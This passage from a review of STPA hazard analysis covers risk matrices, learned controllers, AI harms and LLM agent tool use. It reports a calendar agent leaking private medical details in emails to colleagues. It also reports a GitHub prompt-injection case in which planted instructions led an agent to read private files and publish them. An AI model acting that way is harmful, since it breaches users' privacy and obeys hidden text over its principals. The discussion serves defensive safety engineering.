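The mathematical objection is firmer, because a matrix can put risks in the wrong order even when every estimate is correct. Leveson cites work by Anthony Cox from 2008, which found that matrices can do worse than random choice when the more frequent risks tend to be the less severe ones. The US military's standard matrix, which Leveson reproduces, can be used to show how risks end up in the wrong order. Suppose that "probable" means a chance of 1 to 10 percent, "occasional" means 0.1 to 1 percent, and "marginal" damage costs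 between $100,000 and $1 million (all invented figures):

| Risk | Chance | Damage | Matrix rating | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1% (probable) | $110,000 (marginal) | Serious | $1,210 |
| B | 0.9% (occasional) | $900,000 (marginal) | Medium | $8,100 |

A manager who followed the ratings would deal with A first, although B has an expected cost nearly seven times as high.

This is a good argument against sorting numbers into broad categories, but not against using probabilities, because the correct order in the last column comes from multiplying the probabilities by the costs. To reject probabilities altogether, Leveson needs her other claim, that nobody can estimate them well for new systems full of software. She says that the few scientific evaluations of full probabilistic risk analysis had poor results, citing a 2002 study of chemical plants and her own earlier book.

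### Ranking by strength of controls

Leveson would keep the matrix but change what goes into it. Analysts would rate hazards instead of component failures. In place of likelihood, they would judge how strongly the design can control each cause, for example on this scale:

1. Designers can eliminate the cause.
2. Designers can make the cause less common or keep it under control.
3. The system or its operators can detect the cause and limit the harm.
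4. Only training and procedures are available.

In Tempe, Uber relied on a person to watch the road, which would rank at or near the bottom of the scale. Leveson still accepts calculations for hardware, where engineers can work out how much a backup part reduces the chance of failure. By 2026 she had also redefined risk, basing it on the strength of the controls instead of on probability and severity.

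A team can use the scale before anyone has failure data, and it encourages designers to remove a cause instead of writing another procedure. But it leaves out how often the cause arises, so a problem that occurs every rainy night gets the same rank as one that occurs once in ten years if the controls are equally strong.

It also has some of the matrix's faults. Leveson objects that a matrix's categories don't support sophisticated calculations. But for a NASA study of hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions, her team had experts rate the cost and difficulty of each safety measure as low, medium or high, and its effectiveness from 1 to 4. They then combined these ratings with severity scores in weighted averages. Different weights could have changed how the designs ranked, much as a matrix's ratings depend on where its categories begin and end.

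A large STPA can produce hundreds of unsafe control actions, and neither severity nor strength of controls makes it easy to prioritize them. An analyst can trace each action to its linked losses and rank the actions by the worst loss. But in the invented car, all six actions lead to "death or injury", so they rank equally. Leveson notes the same problem with risk matrices, where assuming the worst case makes every event count as severe.

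A team can use the strength of controls to prioritise unsafe control actions, but only after finding their causes, because the scale rates causes. Finding the causes means writing loss scenarios, which is much of the work that a team with hundreds of unsafe control actions would like to prioritise. Nanda and colleagues rank their unsafe control actions by severity and likelihood, which relies on the likelihood estimates that Leveson distrusts. The J3307 standard has an appendix on STPA and risk estimation, so its writers evidently saw a need for guidance.

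The order hardly matters for a fix as small as the line of code that cleared the Mars lander's flag, because estimating the probability could take more work than making the repair. Priorities matter for bigger changes, such as adding a hydraulic pump or limiting a car's speed. Leveson offers no test of whether her scale identifies the hazards that later cause accidents any better than a matrix does.

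## Adapting STPA to machine-learning components

To write a loss scenario, an STPA analyst has to describe the controller's control algorithm and process model. Engineers who train a neural network write neither. They choose a network design, training data and a goal, and a program adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, until the results are good enough. The finished network may brake a car competently without containing any rule or variable that an analyst could read. Its behaviour also depends on choices people made during development, outside the control loop that analysts usually draw.

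Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, traces the Mars Polar Lander crash to one wrong entry in the thruster controller's process model, the touchdown flag stored in the software. If a trained network had controlled the engines, the same mistake might have been spread over thousands of weights, leaving analysts no single variable that meant "landed".

The invented car would have a similar problem if its designers replaced the brake controller with a network trained on simulated drives. If false detections in the simulator vanished quickly, training might produce a network that tended to ignore new tracks. This would be much the same flaw as before, but nobody could find it by looking for a 0.6-second rule. Engineers could still run the test in which the obstacle's class changes three times, and see the car hit it. But the analyst devised that test by comparing the rules of two components,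 and one of those rules would no longer be written down.

### What a process model means for a trained network

Analysts can do much of an STPA without seeing inside the controller. Braking too late is unsafe whatever produced the command, so they can list losses, hazards and unsafe control actions for a neural network as they would for ordinary software. They run into difficulty when they have to explain why the network would brake late.

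STPA has always covered people, whose reasoning is also hard to inspect. However, an analyst can interview a pilot, read the pilot's procedures and make a fair guess at what a tired person would misunderstand, and none of these methods carries over reliably to a neural network.

A footnote in the *STPA Handbook* suggests that a process model does not have to be explicit. Many simple controllers have three settings, which determine how strongly they respond to an error, to its build-up over time and to its rate of change. Leveson and Thomas treat these settings as beliefs about how the controlled process behaves, and poor tuning as a flaw in those beliefs. By the same reasoning, a neural network's weights contain a process model, although, unlike the three settings, individual weights usually have no function that an engineer can identify.

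Machine learning also blurs the line between process model and control algorithm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) lists a flawed process model among the causes of one scenario, explaining that developers had trained the AI agent to value privacy highly. In ordinary software, that preference would belong to the rule for choosing commands, which is separate from the program's record of the world. Training adjusts both at once, so an analyst who sees a bad command may not be able to tell which of them caused it.

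### What researchers had tried by 2023

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, searched for papers that combined STPA or STAMP with machine learning, robotics or autonomous systems. They found 144 and kept 31, published from 2015 to 2023. Eleven of these concern road vehicles, six mobile or collaborative robots, and five ships. Others cover drones, a crane and a smart television.

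Seventeen of the 31 papers modified STPA. Most of these combined it with another technique, such as fault trees or model checking, or adapted it to security or privacy. These changes would work just as well for a conventional ship or crane, so they do little to make a neural network easier to interpret. All 31 papers produced safety requirements, and four also produced test cases.

The survey is better evidence of interest in autonomous machines than of success with learned components. One surveyed paper describes an STPA software tool, and another uses ChatGPT to help with the analysis. Qi and colleagues found that only two of the 31 papers modelled how developers build the system as well as how it operates, and that none looked inside a component. They proposed an extension called DeepSTPA to fill both gaps.

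### Developers as controllers

DeepSTPA's first addition is a set of control loops for development, which cover preparing the data and training, evaluating and deploying the model. Developers are modeled as controllers, whose choices at one stage determine what the next stage receives.

Qi and colleagues tried this on an automatic emergency brake that used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for good results. The network estimates how much future reward each possible action would bring, and the system normally picks the action with the highest estimate. They give five examples of unsafe control actions:

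| | Unsafe control action | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The developer designs an incomplete reward function | Preparing the simulator |
| UCA-2 | The developer chooses wrong settings for training | Training |
| UCA-3 | The braking component does not give the correct signal | Operation |
| UCA-4 | A layer that extracts features uses too large a window or step, and loses information | Inside the network |
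| UCA-5 | The network's highest estimate of future reward differs from the true maximum | Inside the network |

UCA-1 is the most useful of these. If developers reward avoiding collisions but forget to penalise needless braking, training could produce a car that brakes for shadows. A diagram of the finished car would show the bad braking but not the decision behind it. The entry needs a context, because whether a reward function is incomplete depends on its purpose. A fuller version might read: "The developer starts training with no penalty for needless braking, when the car will drive in traffic."

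Qi and colleagues say that ordinary STPA finds UCA-3 easily but cannot find UCA-1 or UCA-2 without the development loops. This is true when the analysis covers only the finished car, but STPA does not require that limit. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes using the original steps, unaltered, to analyze how a training dataset is prepared.

Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, also used ordinary STPA to draw development loops. The Aerospace Corporation, where they work, uses a language-processing system to search managers' weekly reports for problems that affect several customers. One model picks out negative passages, and another compares them across customers. A person then reviews passages that are at least 65 percent similar.

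The developer is the controller in the loop for tuning the first model. The control action is the tuning criteria, and the feedback is the training results. The process model is the false-positive rate achieved so far, which the developer compares with the required rate. The analyst can write this process model down and check it. It could be wrong, for instance, if managers later write reports in a different style from those used in training.

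Another of their loops contains no model. In it, the chief engineer's office trains managers to report bad news and tracks how many negative items they send. If managers leave problems out of their reports, the software cannot find those problems, however well it works.

Crombie and Byrne drew 13 control structures and derived more than 100 mitigations. They report 69 scenarios leading to unsafe control actions, 19 of them from flawed process models, but the categories on their slide add up to 83. Either total is a poor measure of how much they discovered, because 39 scenarios came from applying the same three generic causes to every control structure.

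### Looking inside the network

DeepSTPA's second addition is to divide the network into its *layers*, the successive stages of calculation between input and output. Qi and colleagues argue that finding a cause inside the model can make a hazard easier to identify and fix, and they give UCA-4 and UCA-5 as examples.

Neither UCA-4 nor UCA-5 really describes a control action. The handbook reserves that term for decisions made to achieve a goal, and says that influencing another component is not enough. A layer passes numbers to the next layer and has no goal. They would make more sense as possible causes of UCA-3, in the step where analysts write loss scenarios.

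Even as causes, they don't explain much. For UCA-5, Qi and colleagues suggest that the network might generalise poorly, need too many training examples or receive rewards too rarely. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts against listing isolated factors like these. They could apply to almost any network trained this way, so a braking engineer would learn little from them about when this car might fail to stop. The remedies are similarly general. One is to replay past experiences during training, but the brake's training, as described, already includes a store of them for that purpose.

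Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA. They rate STPA's identification of hazards and causes as "partially" comprehensive and DeepSTPA's as fully comprehensive, though they also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. They assigned these ratings themselves and don't report how many hazards or causes each method found. They took the STPA analysis from another team's paper, which covered a basic emergency brake with sensors, a controller and actuators. The result shows that a larger diagram has room for more entries, but not that the extra entries would prevent accidents.

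### RL-STPA

In the more recent *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) experiment on the network's behaviour instead of searching inside it for causes. They analyse a *policy*, the mapping from observations to actions that reinforcement learning produces. They say that applying STPA naively would mean considering every combination of situation and action at once, which soon becomes impossible. With US Army funding, they developed their method and tried it on a simulated delivery drone flying through a forest.

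The first step is ordinary STPA. The drone's losses include injury, property damage and a failed mission. Its hazards are flying too close to an obstacle, not reaching the target, and not recovering from an excessive manoeuvre. The main constraint is to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles.

RL-STPA then departs from the usual method. Instead of drawing a control structure, analysts divide the mission into subtasks. They can do this by time, by expert judgement, or by grouping situations that produce similar activity in the network. Senczyszyn and colleagues looked at successful flights and divided them by time into three subtasks:

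1. Take-off and flight towards the target.
2. Avoiding obstacles.
3. Descent and landing.

Choosing only successful flights can leave out examples of recovery, because a drone doesn't need to recover if it never gets into trouble. The list of hazards includes recovery from an excessive manoeuvre, but this recovery has no subtask of its own.

Analysts next list unsafe control actions for each subtask, using the standard types. For the second subtask, these include failing to avoid an obstacle, avoiding one that isn't there, and reacting too late. A learned policy may contain no separate command to avoid an obstacle, so analysts use "avoid the obstacle" as a name for a stretch of behaviour. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest that "unsafe agent actions" might be a better term than "unsafe control actions".

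#### Searching for failures

To find loss scenarios, analysts fly the drone under *perturbations*, which are disturbances such as sensor noise, delayed responses, wind and fog. They vary the strength of each disturbance in steps and look for conditions in which the drone starts to fail. They then try to explain the results, whereas STPA analysts normally explain how an unsafe action could happen before designing a test for it.

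Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the drone for 20 million time steps and report results for obstacle avoidance, with 20 flights in each condition they describe in detail. The drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a point on the other side:

| Wind (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9.0 | 55% |
| 18.0 | 40% |

The rate was 90 percent with a cluster of three trees and no wind. They attribute the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or, in wind, sometimes too strong.

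They conclude from these results that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, among obstacles like those in its training. The numbers don't support this. At 4.5 m/s the drone failed on about one flight in 20. Even in still air with a single tree, it sometimes came closer than 0.25 metres, which violates the main constraint and is the first hazard on their list. They did not count this as a loss because the drone still got past the tree, but STPA is supposed to assume the worst case.

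Twenty flights are also too few to establish safety. A drone that failed on 14 percent of its flights would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 20 without a failure. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand flights, engineers would need about 3,000 flights without a failure, all under the same conditions.

The number of flights needed rises quickly as testing becomes more thorough. The method lists eight kinds of disturbance. Five settings of each would give 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations, and flying each combination 20 times would take nearly 8 million flights per subtask. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge this burden and propose concentrating future searches on risky regions.

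A grid of this kind can also miss flaws that depend on timing. The hypothetical car fails when an obstacle's class changes at particular moments, which no setting for wind or fog represents. Testers would find this flaw only if they thought to treat class changes as a disturbance and varied their timing.

#### Returning the results to training

Analysts can use the failures to limit where the drone flies, or to retrain it. Senczyszyn and colleagues decided that the training had not included enough wind. They added training stages of 3 million time steps at each wind level, and changed the reward to penalise flying too close to obstacles. After retraining, analysts return to the subtasks and test again, until the drone meets the safety criteria.

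They do not report what happened after retraining, citing lack of space, so there is no evidence yet that the loop makes the drone safer. Retraining can also make the tests less informative. If developers train the drone on the same winds and trees that they use to judge it, it may improve only in those conditions, so they would need to reserve others for a final test.

They also don't compare the method with an ordinary robustness test. A drone with little training in wind flew badly in wind, which an engineer could have guessed without an STPA. The method's potential advantage is that analysts choose tests based on hazards and cover every phase of the mission. Demonstrating that advantage would require finding a dangerous failure that standard testing had missed.

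### Does this bring decomposition back?

DeepSTPA divides a network into layers and RL-STPA divides a mission into subtasks, so both seem open to Leveson's objection to decomposition.

Senczyszyn and colleagues train the policy on the whole mission, so that it can learn to balance several goals, and divide the mission only to evaluate it. The division doesn't affect the policy because they train a single controller instead of building three and joining them together.

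Testing each subtask separately can miss failures that occur between subtasks. In the obstacle test, the drone always starts at the same distance from the tree. On a real delivery, it might arrive fast, tilted and off course after a gust during the previous subtask, or have to avoid a tree while starting its descent. A drone could therefore pass all three tests and still crash during the transition from one subtask to the next. Separate tests repeat the assumption behind component-by-component analysis, that a part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, but apply it to the stages of a mission. Engineers could reduce the problem by starting each test from conditions recorded at the end of the previous subtask, and by also introducing disturbances during complete missions.

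The handbook allows analysts to examine a controller in more detail. In its airliner example, they start with one brake computer and later divide it into an automatic braking controller and a hydraulic controller. Each has a responsibility that the analysts can trace to a safety constraint, and the diagram shows the commands and feedback between them.

A developer who designs the reward function has a responsibility of this kind. A flight subtask has one too, such as keeping the drone 0.25 metres from trees. A layer usually doesn't, because developers don't assign individual layers tasks such as noticing cyclists. Whether a layer's window is too large also depends on the camera, the other layers and the training data. Dividing a network into layers is therefore much closer to the decomposition that Leveson criticises, and her objection still applies even if the division helps locate causes.

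### Making a network obey a constraint

Even when STPA produces the right constraint, it is harder to enforce in a neural network than in ordinary software. A programmer can write the constraint into ordinary code, and a reviewer can check the line. Developers of a neural network can add training examples or change the reward, but that only makes the desired behaviour more likely. A drone trained with a penalty for flying near trees may still fly close to them if the shortcut earns more reward than the penalty takes away.

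This also breaks traceability from hazard to design. An engineer can link a constraint to a reward function and test results, but not to the part of the network that satisfies it. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) describes specifying such requirements systematically as one of the most significant challenges in assuring the safety of these systems.

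The STPA handbook says explicitly that showing a command in a control structure does not guarantee that it will be obeyed. Senczyszyn and colleagues likewise say their method cannot give formal guarantees for arbitrary networks or promise to find every loss scenario. They add that mathematical verification of networks scales badly and usually requires simplified policies.

Another approach is to leave the network unread and put something readable between it and the machine. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, planned a hypothetical flight test in which a network steers an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. A separate monitor checks each command before the aircraft carries it out. If *u*_des is the network's command and *x* is the state of the aircraft, the monitor chooses the command *u* that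 solves:

- minimise ‖*u*_des − *u*‖², subject to *BC*ᵢ(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every constraint *i*

It therefore changes the network's command as little as it can while satisfying every constraint. The constraints have to account for future positions, because an aircraft can be at a legal distance and still be closing too fast to avoid a collision.

For the invented car, the margin to protect would be *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*, the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. The monitor could let the network drive freely while *h* was large, restrict it as *h* shrank, and brake fully before *h* reached zero. It would work the same way whether the network had learned to ignore new tracks or had some other, unsuspected flaw.

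Hobbs and colleagues used monitors to watch for collisions and departures from the permitted airspace. They also listed "soft" constraints, such as staying out of the other aircraft's jet wash, which they would encourage in training but not strictly enforce. A second automatic system would return control to a human safety pilot if the aircraft exceeded speed, angle or other limits. STPA suits this arrangement well, because the monitor, the pilots and the ground staff have rules and process models that an analyst can describe.

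Senczyszyn and colleagues are only partly right that such monitors struggle with behaviour that designers did not anticipate. A monitor that enforces a minimum distance does not need information about why the network is about to violate it. But somebody must first identify the hazard and express it in terms the monitor can measure. That is practical for two aircraft that report their positions, in daylight and good weather, with no other traffic nearby. It is harder on a street, where the monitor must detect obstacles. If it relies on the same perception software as the network, one missed detection defeats both. In Tempe, Volvo's emergency brake, which had its own radar but was switched off, could have provided a separate check.

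## Case studies of AI applications: algorithmic harm and tool-using agents

Unfair treatment, misinformation and leaked data are harder to measure than the distance between two aircraft, and people often disagree about whether they have happened. STPA defines a loss broadly enough to cover these harms, so an analyst who wants to study them mainly needs a different list of losses.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Shalaleh Rismani, Roel Dobbe and AJung Moon turn this idea into a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The guide is for people who build machine-learning products and may never have drawn a control structure. PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but applies them to a company's development process as well as the finished product.

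### From accidents to social harms

PHASE analysts ask stakeholders what they value, then consider the loss of each of those things. The guide sorts losses into three groups: safety-critical (death, injury), performance-related (wasted time, a damaged reputation) and sociotechnical (loss of justice, privacy or creativity). Hazards then follow as in any STPA. Three harms come out like this:

| Harm | System | Loss | Hazard |
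|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment | COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend | Justice | The judge misunderstands the prediction |
| Misinformation | An image generator that a filmmaker uses | Quality, reputation | The finished video spreads false and harmful information |
| Leaked data | An AI agent that manages a calendar | Privacy | An email to colleagues contains private information |

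The first difficulty is that a loss such as "justice" does not convert neatly into a constraint. Everyone can recognise a crashed aircraft, but a program can be fair by one reasonable standard and unfair by another. Suppose a program flags defendants as high risk, with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and would reoffend | 400 | 160 |
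| Flagged, but would not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, the program flags 80 percent of the people who would reoffend, and 80 percent of its flags are correct. But a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. As long as the program wrongly flags some people, no useful setting can make all three rates equal across the groups, because the groups reoffend at different rates.

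Stakeholders have to decide which of these rates should be equal when they define the loss, because STPA cannot determine this for them. PHASE's COMPAS example defines the loss only as "loss of justice". The hazards in that example include inaccurate predictions, data that leave out some racial groups, and developers who don't understand how the model works. A program with the figures above could be fairly accurate, well understood and trained on both groups, and still wrongly flag far more people in one of them.

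The COMPAS list of losses also includes damage to the reputation of Northpointe, the company behind the program, alongside loss of justice. Preventing one can conflict with preventing the other, because a company can protect its reputation by hiding a program's unfairness instead of fixing it.

#### When the paperwork becomes the loss

Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, widen the idea of loss much further. They use STPA to build a checklist for AI ethics, and their eight losses for transparency include missing documentation and missing explanations. One line of their analysis runs as follows:

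- **Loss:** The system can no longer explain its choices in a way all users understand.
- **Hazard:** Nobody receives an explanation of the model or its outputs.
- **Unethical action:** The AI system does not explain the model or its outputs.
- **Constraint:** The system should provide explanations.

This states the same idea in four ways. In an ordinary STPA, the hazard and the loss are different, and the analyst learns something by working out how the hazard leads to the loss. Here both are the system's lack of explanations, so the analyst learns nothing new.

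Zhou and Chen's case study is a program that shortlists job applicants. They describe how the supplier answers the checklist and how reviewers accept each answer or send it back. They do not list any hazards that this process found in the hiring program, or report whether its shortlists became fairer. A better analysis would start with an applicant who loses a fair chance at a job. The missing explanation would then be listed as a cause, because it is one reason a recruiter didn't notice that the program was ranking women lower.

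### A sepsis alert for premature babies

In PHASE's own case studies, Rismani led the analysis of three systems and divided each into three parts, covering development and use, which produced nine control diagrams.

The first system is a linear regression model that a team at a Dutch hospital is developing to predict late-onset sepsis, a dangerous illness that premature babies can develop after their first week. It is meant to warn doctors before they would otherwise suspect the illness. Late treatment can kill a baby, but unnecessary antibiotics also do harm, so both missed cases and false alarms matter. The losses are death or injury, wasted time, damage to a doctor's credibility and breaches of privacy.

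During development, one team selects records from the hospital's database and prepares them for training. A data scientist then chooses a model, tunes it and simulates its use, with advice from doctors. On the ward, the doctor orders blood tests and prescribes treatment.

The alert's place in this structure depends on hospital policy. If doctors are free to ignore the alert, it is feedback and they are in control. If the hospital requires them to act on it, it is a command, and the software sits above them in the diagram. The hospital could switch from the first arrangement to the second by issuing a memo, without changing the software.

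One unsafe control action and its scenario can be written out like this:

- **UCA:** The doctor orders a blood test too late when a baby has sepsis.
- **Scenario:** The alert does not sound, and the doctor takes its silence to mean that the risk is low.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon argue that a review of the model alone would miss hazards like this. An auditor could find the model's accuracy and fairness acceptable even if doctors on the ward trust it too much or misread its alarms.

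Some invented figures show how that could happen. If the model checks every baby once an hour and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of checks, a ward with 20 babies gets 20 × 24 × 0.01 = 4.8 false alarms a day. An auditor would find that the model is right 99 percent of the time when a baby is healthy, but doctors who get about five false alarms a day might start ignoring the alarms, which is another scenario in the analysis.

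The most useful finding is that some entries in the training data exist only because a doctor already suspected that a baby had sepsis. A model trained on them could learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the illness. It would look accurate on old records, which already reflect the suspicion, but give no warning before a doctor became suspicious, which is the only time a warning is useful. Data scientists call this label leakage, and a good review of the dataset might also catch it, but the reviewer would have to know how doctors on that ward create the records.

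### An automatic insulin pump

The second system is a reinforcement-learning program, still at the research stage in Canada, that would choose insulin doses for people with diabetes. It would run in an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a patient's glucose and pumps in insulin automatically. The losses to be prevented are death or injury, a worse quality of life, inefficiency and cost.

When the device is running, the program sets the size and timing of each dose, the pump delivers it, and a glucose monitor reports the result. The diagram shows no direct feedback from the patient to either the program or the pump. During development, the designer chooses the reward, the simulated patients and the information the program receives, and a doctor comments on the design. After development, doctors prescribe the device and family members help look after the patient.

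- **UCA:** The program sets a larger dose than the patient needs at that time.
- **Scenario:** The designer trained the program on too narrow a range of simulated patients, so its doses do not suit a patient who is unlike them.

This scenario matters because of the project's purpose. Clinical trials often leave out people from minorities and people with other illnesses, so standard doses may suit them less well. The researchers hope that a program that adapts to each patient will do better. If they built their simulator from data on the same kinds of patients as the trials, they could reproduce the problem they set out to solve.

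The analysis also covers mistakes that testing the program in simulation would not reveal, such as a relative misreading an alert or a doctor prescribing the device to an unsuitable patient. But these mistakes can occur with almost any medical device, so an engineer who works on insulin pumps would probably list them without STPA. The diagram also wrongly treats the glucose monitor as a controller whose command is to monitor glucose, although in the handbook's terms a sensor reading is feedback.

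Rismani, Dobbe and Moon say that AI adds a new class of scenario, in which a system's abilities change after its designers have chosen its safeguards. Updates cause the same problem in ordinary software, but a dosing program that keeps learning is harder to manage because it can change without an update.

### An image generator, analysed twice

The third system is a text-to-image generator of the kind filmmakers use for storyboards. The analysis describes a typical product rather than a particular one, and lists six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation.

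In the part of the control structure that covers training data, a responsible-AI team tells a product team what to filter out. The product team then designs the filters and chooses how strict they are.

- **UCA:** The responsible-AI team gives the product team its filtering requirements too late.
- **Scenario:** The responsible-AI team has too many reviews to do at once, so the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters, and harmful images stay in the training data.

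A reviewer who looked only at the dataset might find and remove the harmful images, but the team would still be overloaded when the next dataset arrived.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, had already analysed this system with both STPA and FMEA, which makes it the only PHASE case with a comparison. Rismani led both analyses and spent 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each part of the system. For two of the parts, the counts were:

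| Part of the system | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |

The similar totals mean little, because a failure mode and an unsafe control action are different kinds of entry. Twelve of the 22 failure modes in the training data had clear social or ethical consequences, so FMEA can find such harms even though it wasn't designed to. It also found a harm that was new to the researchers. A filter meant to remove foreign words might remove new English words used by particular social groups, and the generator would then serve artists from those groups badly. The STPA found this harm too.

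The STPA also identified problems between teams, such as the late requirements. FMEA can identify such problems too. One row of the FMEA lists the lack of any requirement to filter sensitive data as a cause of failure. The FMEA started from six filtering steps, and if "send the requirements to the product team" had been a seventh, "sent late" would have been an obvious way for it to fail. STPA's advantage here is that analysts have to ask who controls the filters, which brings the teams into the analysis. However, one person did both analyses, so ideas could easily have passed from one to the other.

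#### Who was missing from the list of losses

The FMEA handled one harm better than the STPA. Among the effects of weak filtering, it includes sexual images of real people made without their consent, and the damage to those people's mental health and reputations. The STPA includes harmful content as a hazard in the training data, but links it only to accessibility, quality and the reputation of the artists and the company, and its list of losses includes no harm to the people shown in the images.

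Rismani and colleagues note that artists worry about their livelihoods and about companies training on their work, but their list of losses includes neither concern, probably because of who helped to write it. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate image generators or manage their release, and held workshops with 15 artists, all of whom had already used the tools in their work. They did not recruit artists who refused to use them.

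Leaving a harm off the initial list of losses matters more in STPA than in FMEA, because every later step has to link back to a loss. If a harm isn't listed, analysts have no formal reason to look for its causes. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon reply that writing the losses down first at least makes an omission visible, so that others can object, but this holds only if those people get to see the list.

### Plausible hazards and observed ones

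Rismani, Dobbe and Moon checked their results by comparing the hazards with published research and consulting experts. They also taught PHASE to graduate students and used the feedback to improve the guide. These checks can show that the hazards are plausible and that people can follow the method, but not that the hazards occur or that fixing them helped anyone.

None of the three systems could have provided that evidence at the time. The sepsis alert was running in *shadow mode*, making predictions that doctors did not use. This can show whether the alarms are accurate, but not whether doctors would trust them too much or learn to ignore them. The insulin program was not treating patients, and the image generator was a composite. For the sepsis and insulin systems, there was also no second method for comparison.

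The sepsis project would be a good place to get better evidence. Before doctors start using the alert, the team could write down which scenarios it expects and how often. Afterwards, the team could count ignored alarms and measure how long doctors take to order a test, both when an alarm sounds and when it fails to. A second team could do an FMEA of the same system at the start, so that the records could be used to test both methods. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend using several analysts and comparing their lists, because the results depend heavily on what each analyst decides to include.

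### From a leaked appointment to a rule that software can enforce

Requirements like "send the filtering rules in good time" depend on people following them. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) want requirements that software can enforce. They study *agents*, which are language models connected to tools such as email, calendars and databases. The model chooses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next.

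Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a work calendar. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the attendees and reveals details of the appointment. No attacker is involved and each tool works as intended, so this is the kind of interaction hazard that Leveson warns about.

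Doshi and colleagues get from this hazard to a rule in a few steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Value | The user values privacy |
| Loss | Private information leaks |
| Hazardous behaviour | The agent puts private information in an email |
| Requirement | Notification emails contain only essential details of the event, unless the user authorises more |
| Specification | An event's details are private to the people attending it, and no email may contain information that is private from its recipient |

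The specification also covers information that the agent derives from other information, which must be at least as private as its sources. In symbols, let *A*(*x*) be the set of people allowed to see *x*. If the agent writes an email *y* using *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then:

- *A*(*y*) ⊆ *A*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *A*(*x*ₙ)
- The agent may send *y* to a person *r* only if *r* ∈ *A*(*y*)

Bob may see the details of his own meeting but not those of the appointment, so the rule allows an email to him based on the meeting alone and blocks any that also draws on the appointment. The software does not have to work out that the appointment is embarrassing. This is an advantage over screening outgoing emails with a second language model, which might not recognise a sensitive title. Like the monitor on the neural-network aircraft, the rule works without anyone knowing why the model would make the mistake.

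A second requirement concerns the order of tool calls. The agent must email every attendee immediately after each change to an event, because attendees need to know when a meeting moves.

These two rules can conflict. Software cannot easily tell which parts of a language model's input influenced a sentence, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once the agent has listed the calendar, every email it writes therefore counts as partly based on the private appointment, and the first rule blocks the email that the second requires. Doshi and colleagues suggest ways around this, such as hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes, using approved templates or asking the user. Their rules sort flows into four groups: blocked, required, allowed without asking, and allowed only if the user confirms. They want to keep the last group small because people who get too many requests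 start approving them out of habit.

#### How much of this is STPA

The example uses only part of the method. It goes from losses to hazardous behaviour and then straight to requirements, without a control structure, a systematic list of unsafe control actions or loss scenarios. A privacy engineer could probably have reached the first rule without STPA.

The missing steps would have been useful because an analyst working through the standard types would ask when *sending* the notification could be unsafe, such as when the calendar has rejected the change. As written, the second rule requires an email after every attempt to change an event, even a failed one, so the agent would tell Bob that his meeting had moved to three o'clock when it was still at noon. The rule also doesn't stop the agent from announcing a change it never tried to make.

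#### What was tested

Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a model of the agent, not on a working agent. They described the tools, messages and privacy labels in Alloy, the logic tool that Daniel Jackson used on Leveson's example, and had it search every sequence of steps up to a fixed limit. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when the rules and required confirmations were included. The agent in the model could still create an event, move it and notify people.

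That is good evidence that the rules are compatible in the cases the model covers, but it doesn't show how they would work in a real agent, because the software to intercept each tool call is still only planned. Measurements of how many risky interactions the rules would cover and how often they would interrupt users are also still planned.

A working version would also depend on correct labels. The rules can protect a private appointment only if it is labelled private, and such labels are minimal and optional in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Doshi and colleagues propose making them compulsory. A company can probably trust the labels on tools it built itself, but a tool from an open marketplace could have wrong labels, and data could then leak even though the software enforced the rules correctly.

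In one case on the code-hosting site GitHub, planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish them. A rule against moving private data into a public tool could have prevented this, provided the labels were correct. But Doshi and colleagues limit their approach to agents with one narrow job, because they think it is too hard to write precise requirements for an agent that could be asked to do anything.

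## STPA for frontier AI developers and loss of control

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. Many of these companies publish safety frameworks that explain how they decide whether a model is safe enough to use. A framework typically sets *capability thresholds*, meaning levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and describes tests for whether a model has reached them. METR, a research organisation, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve of them.

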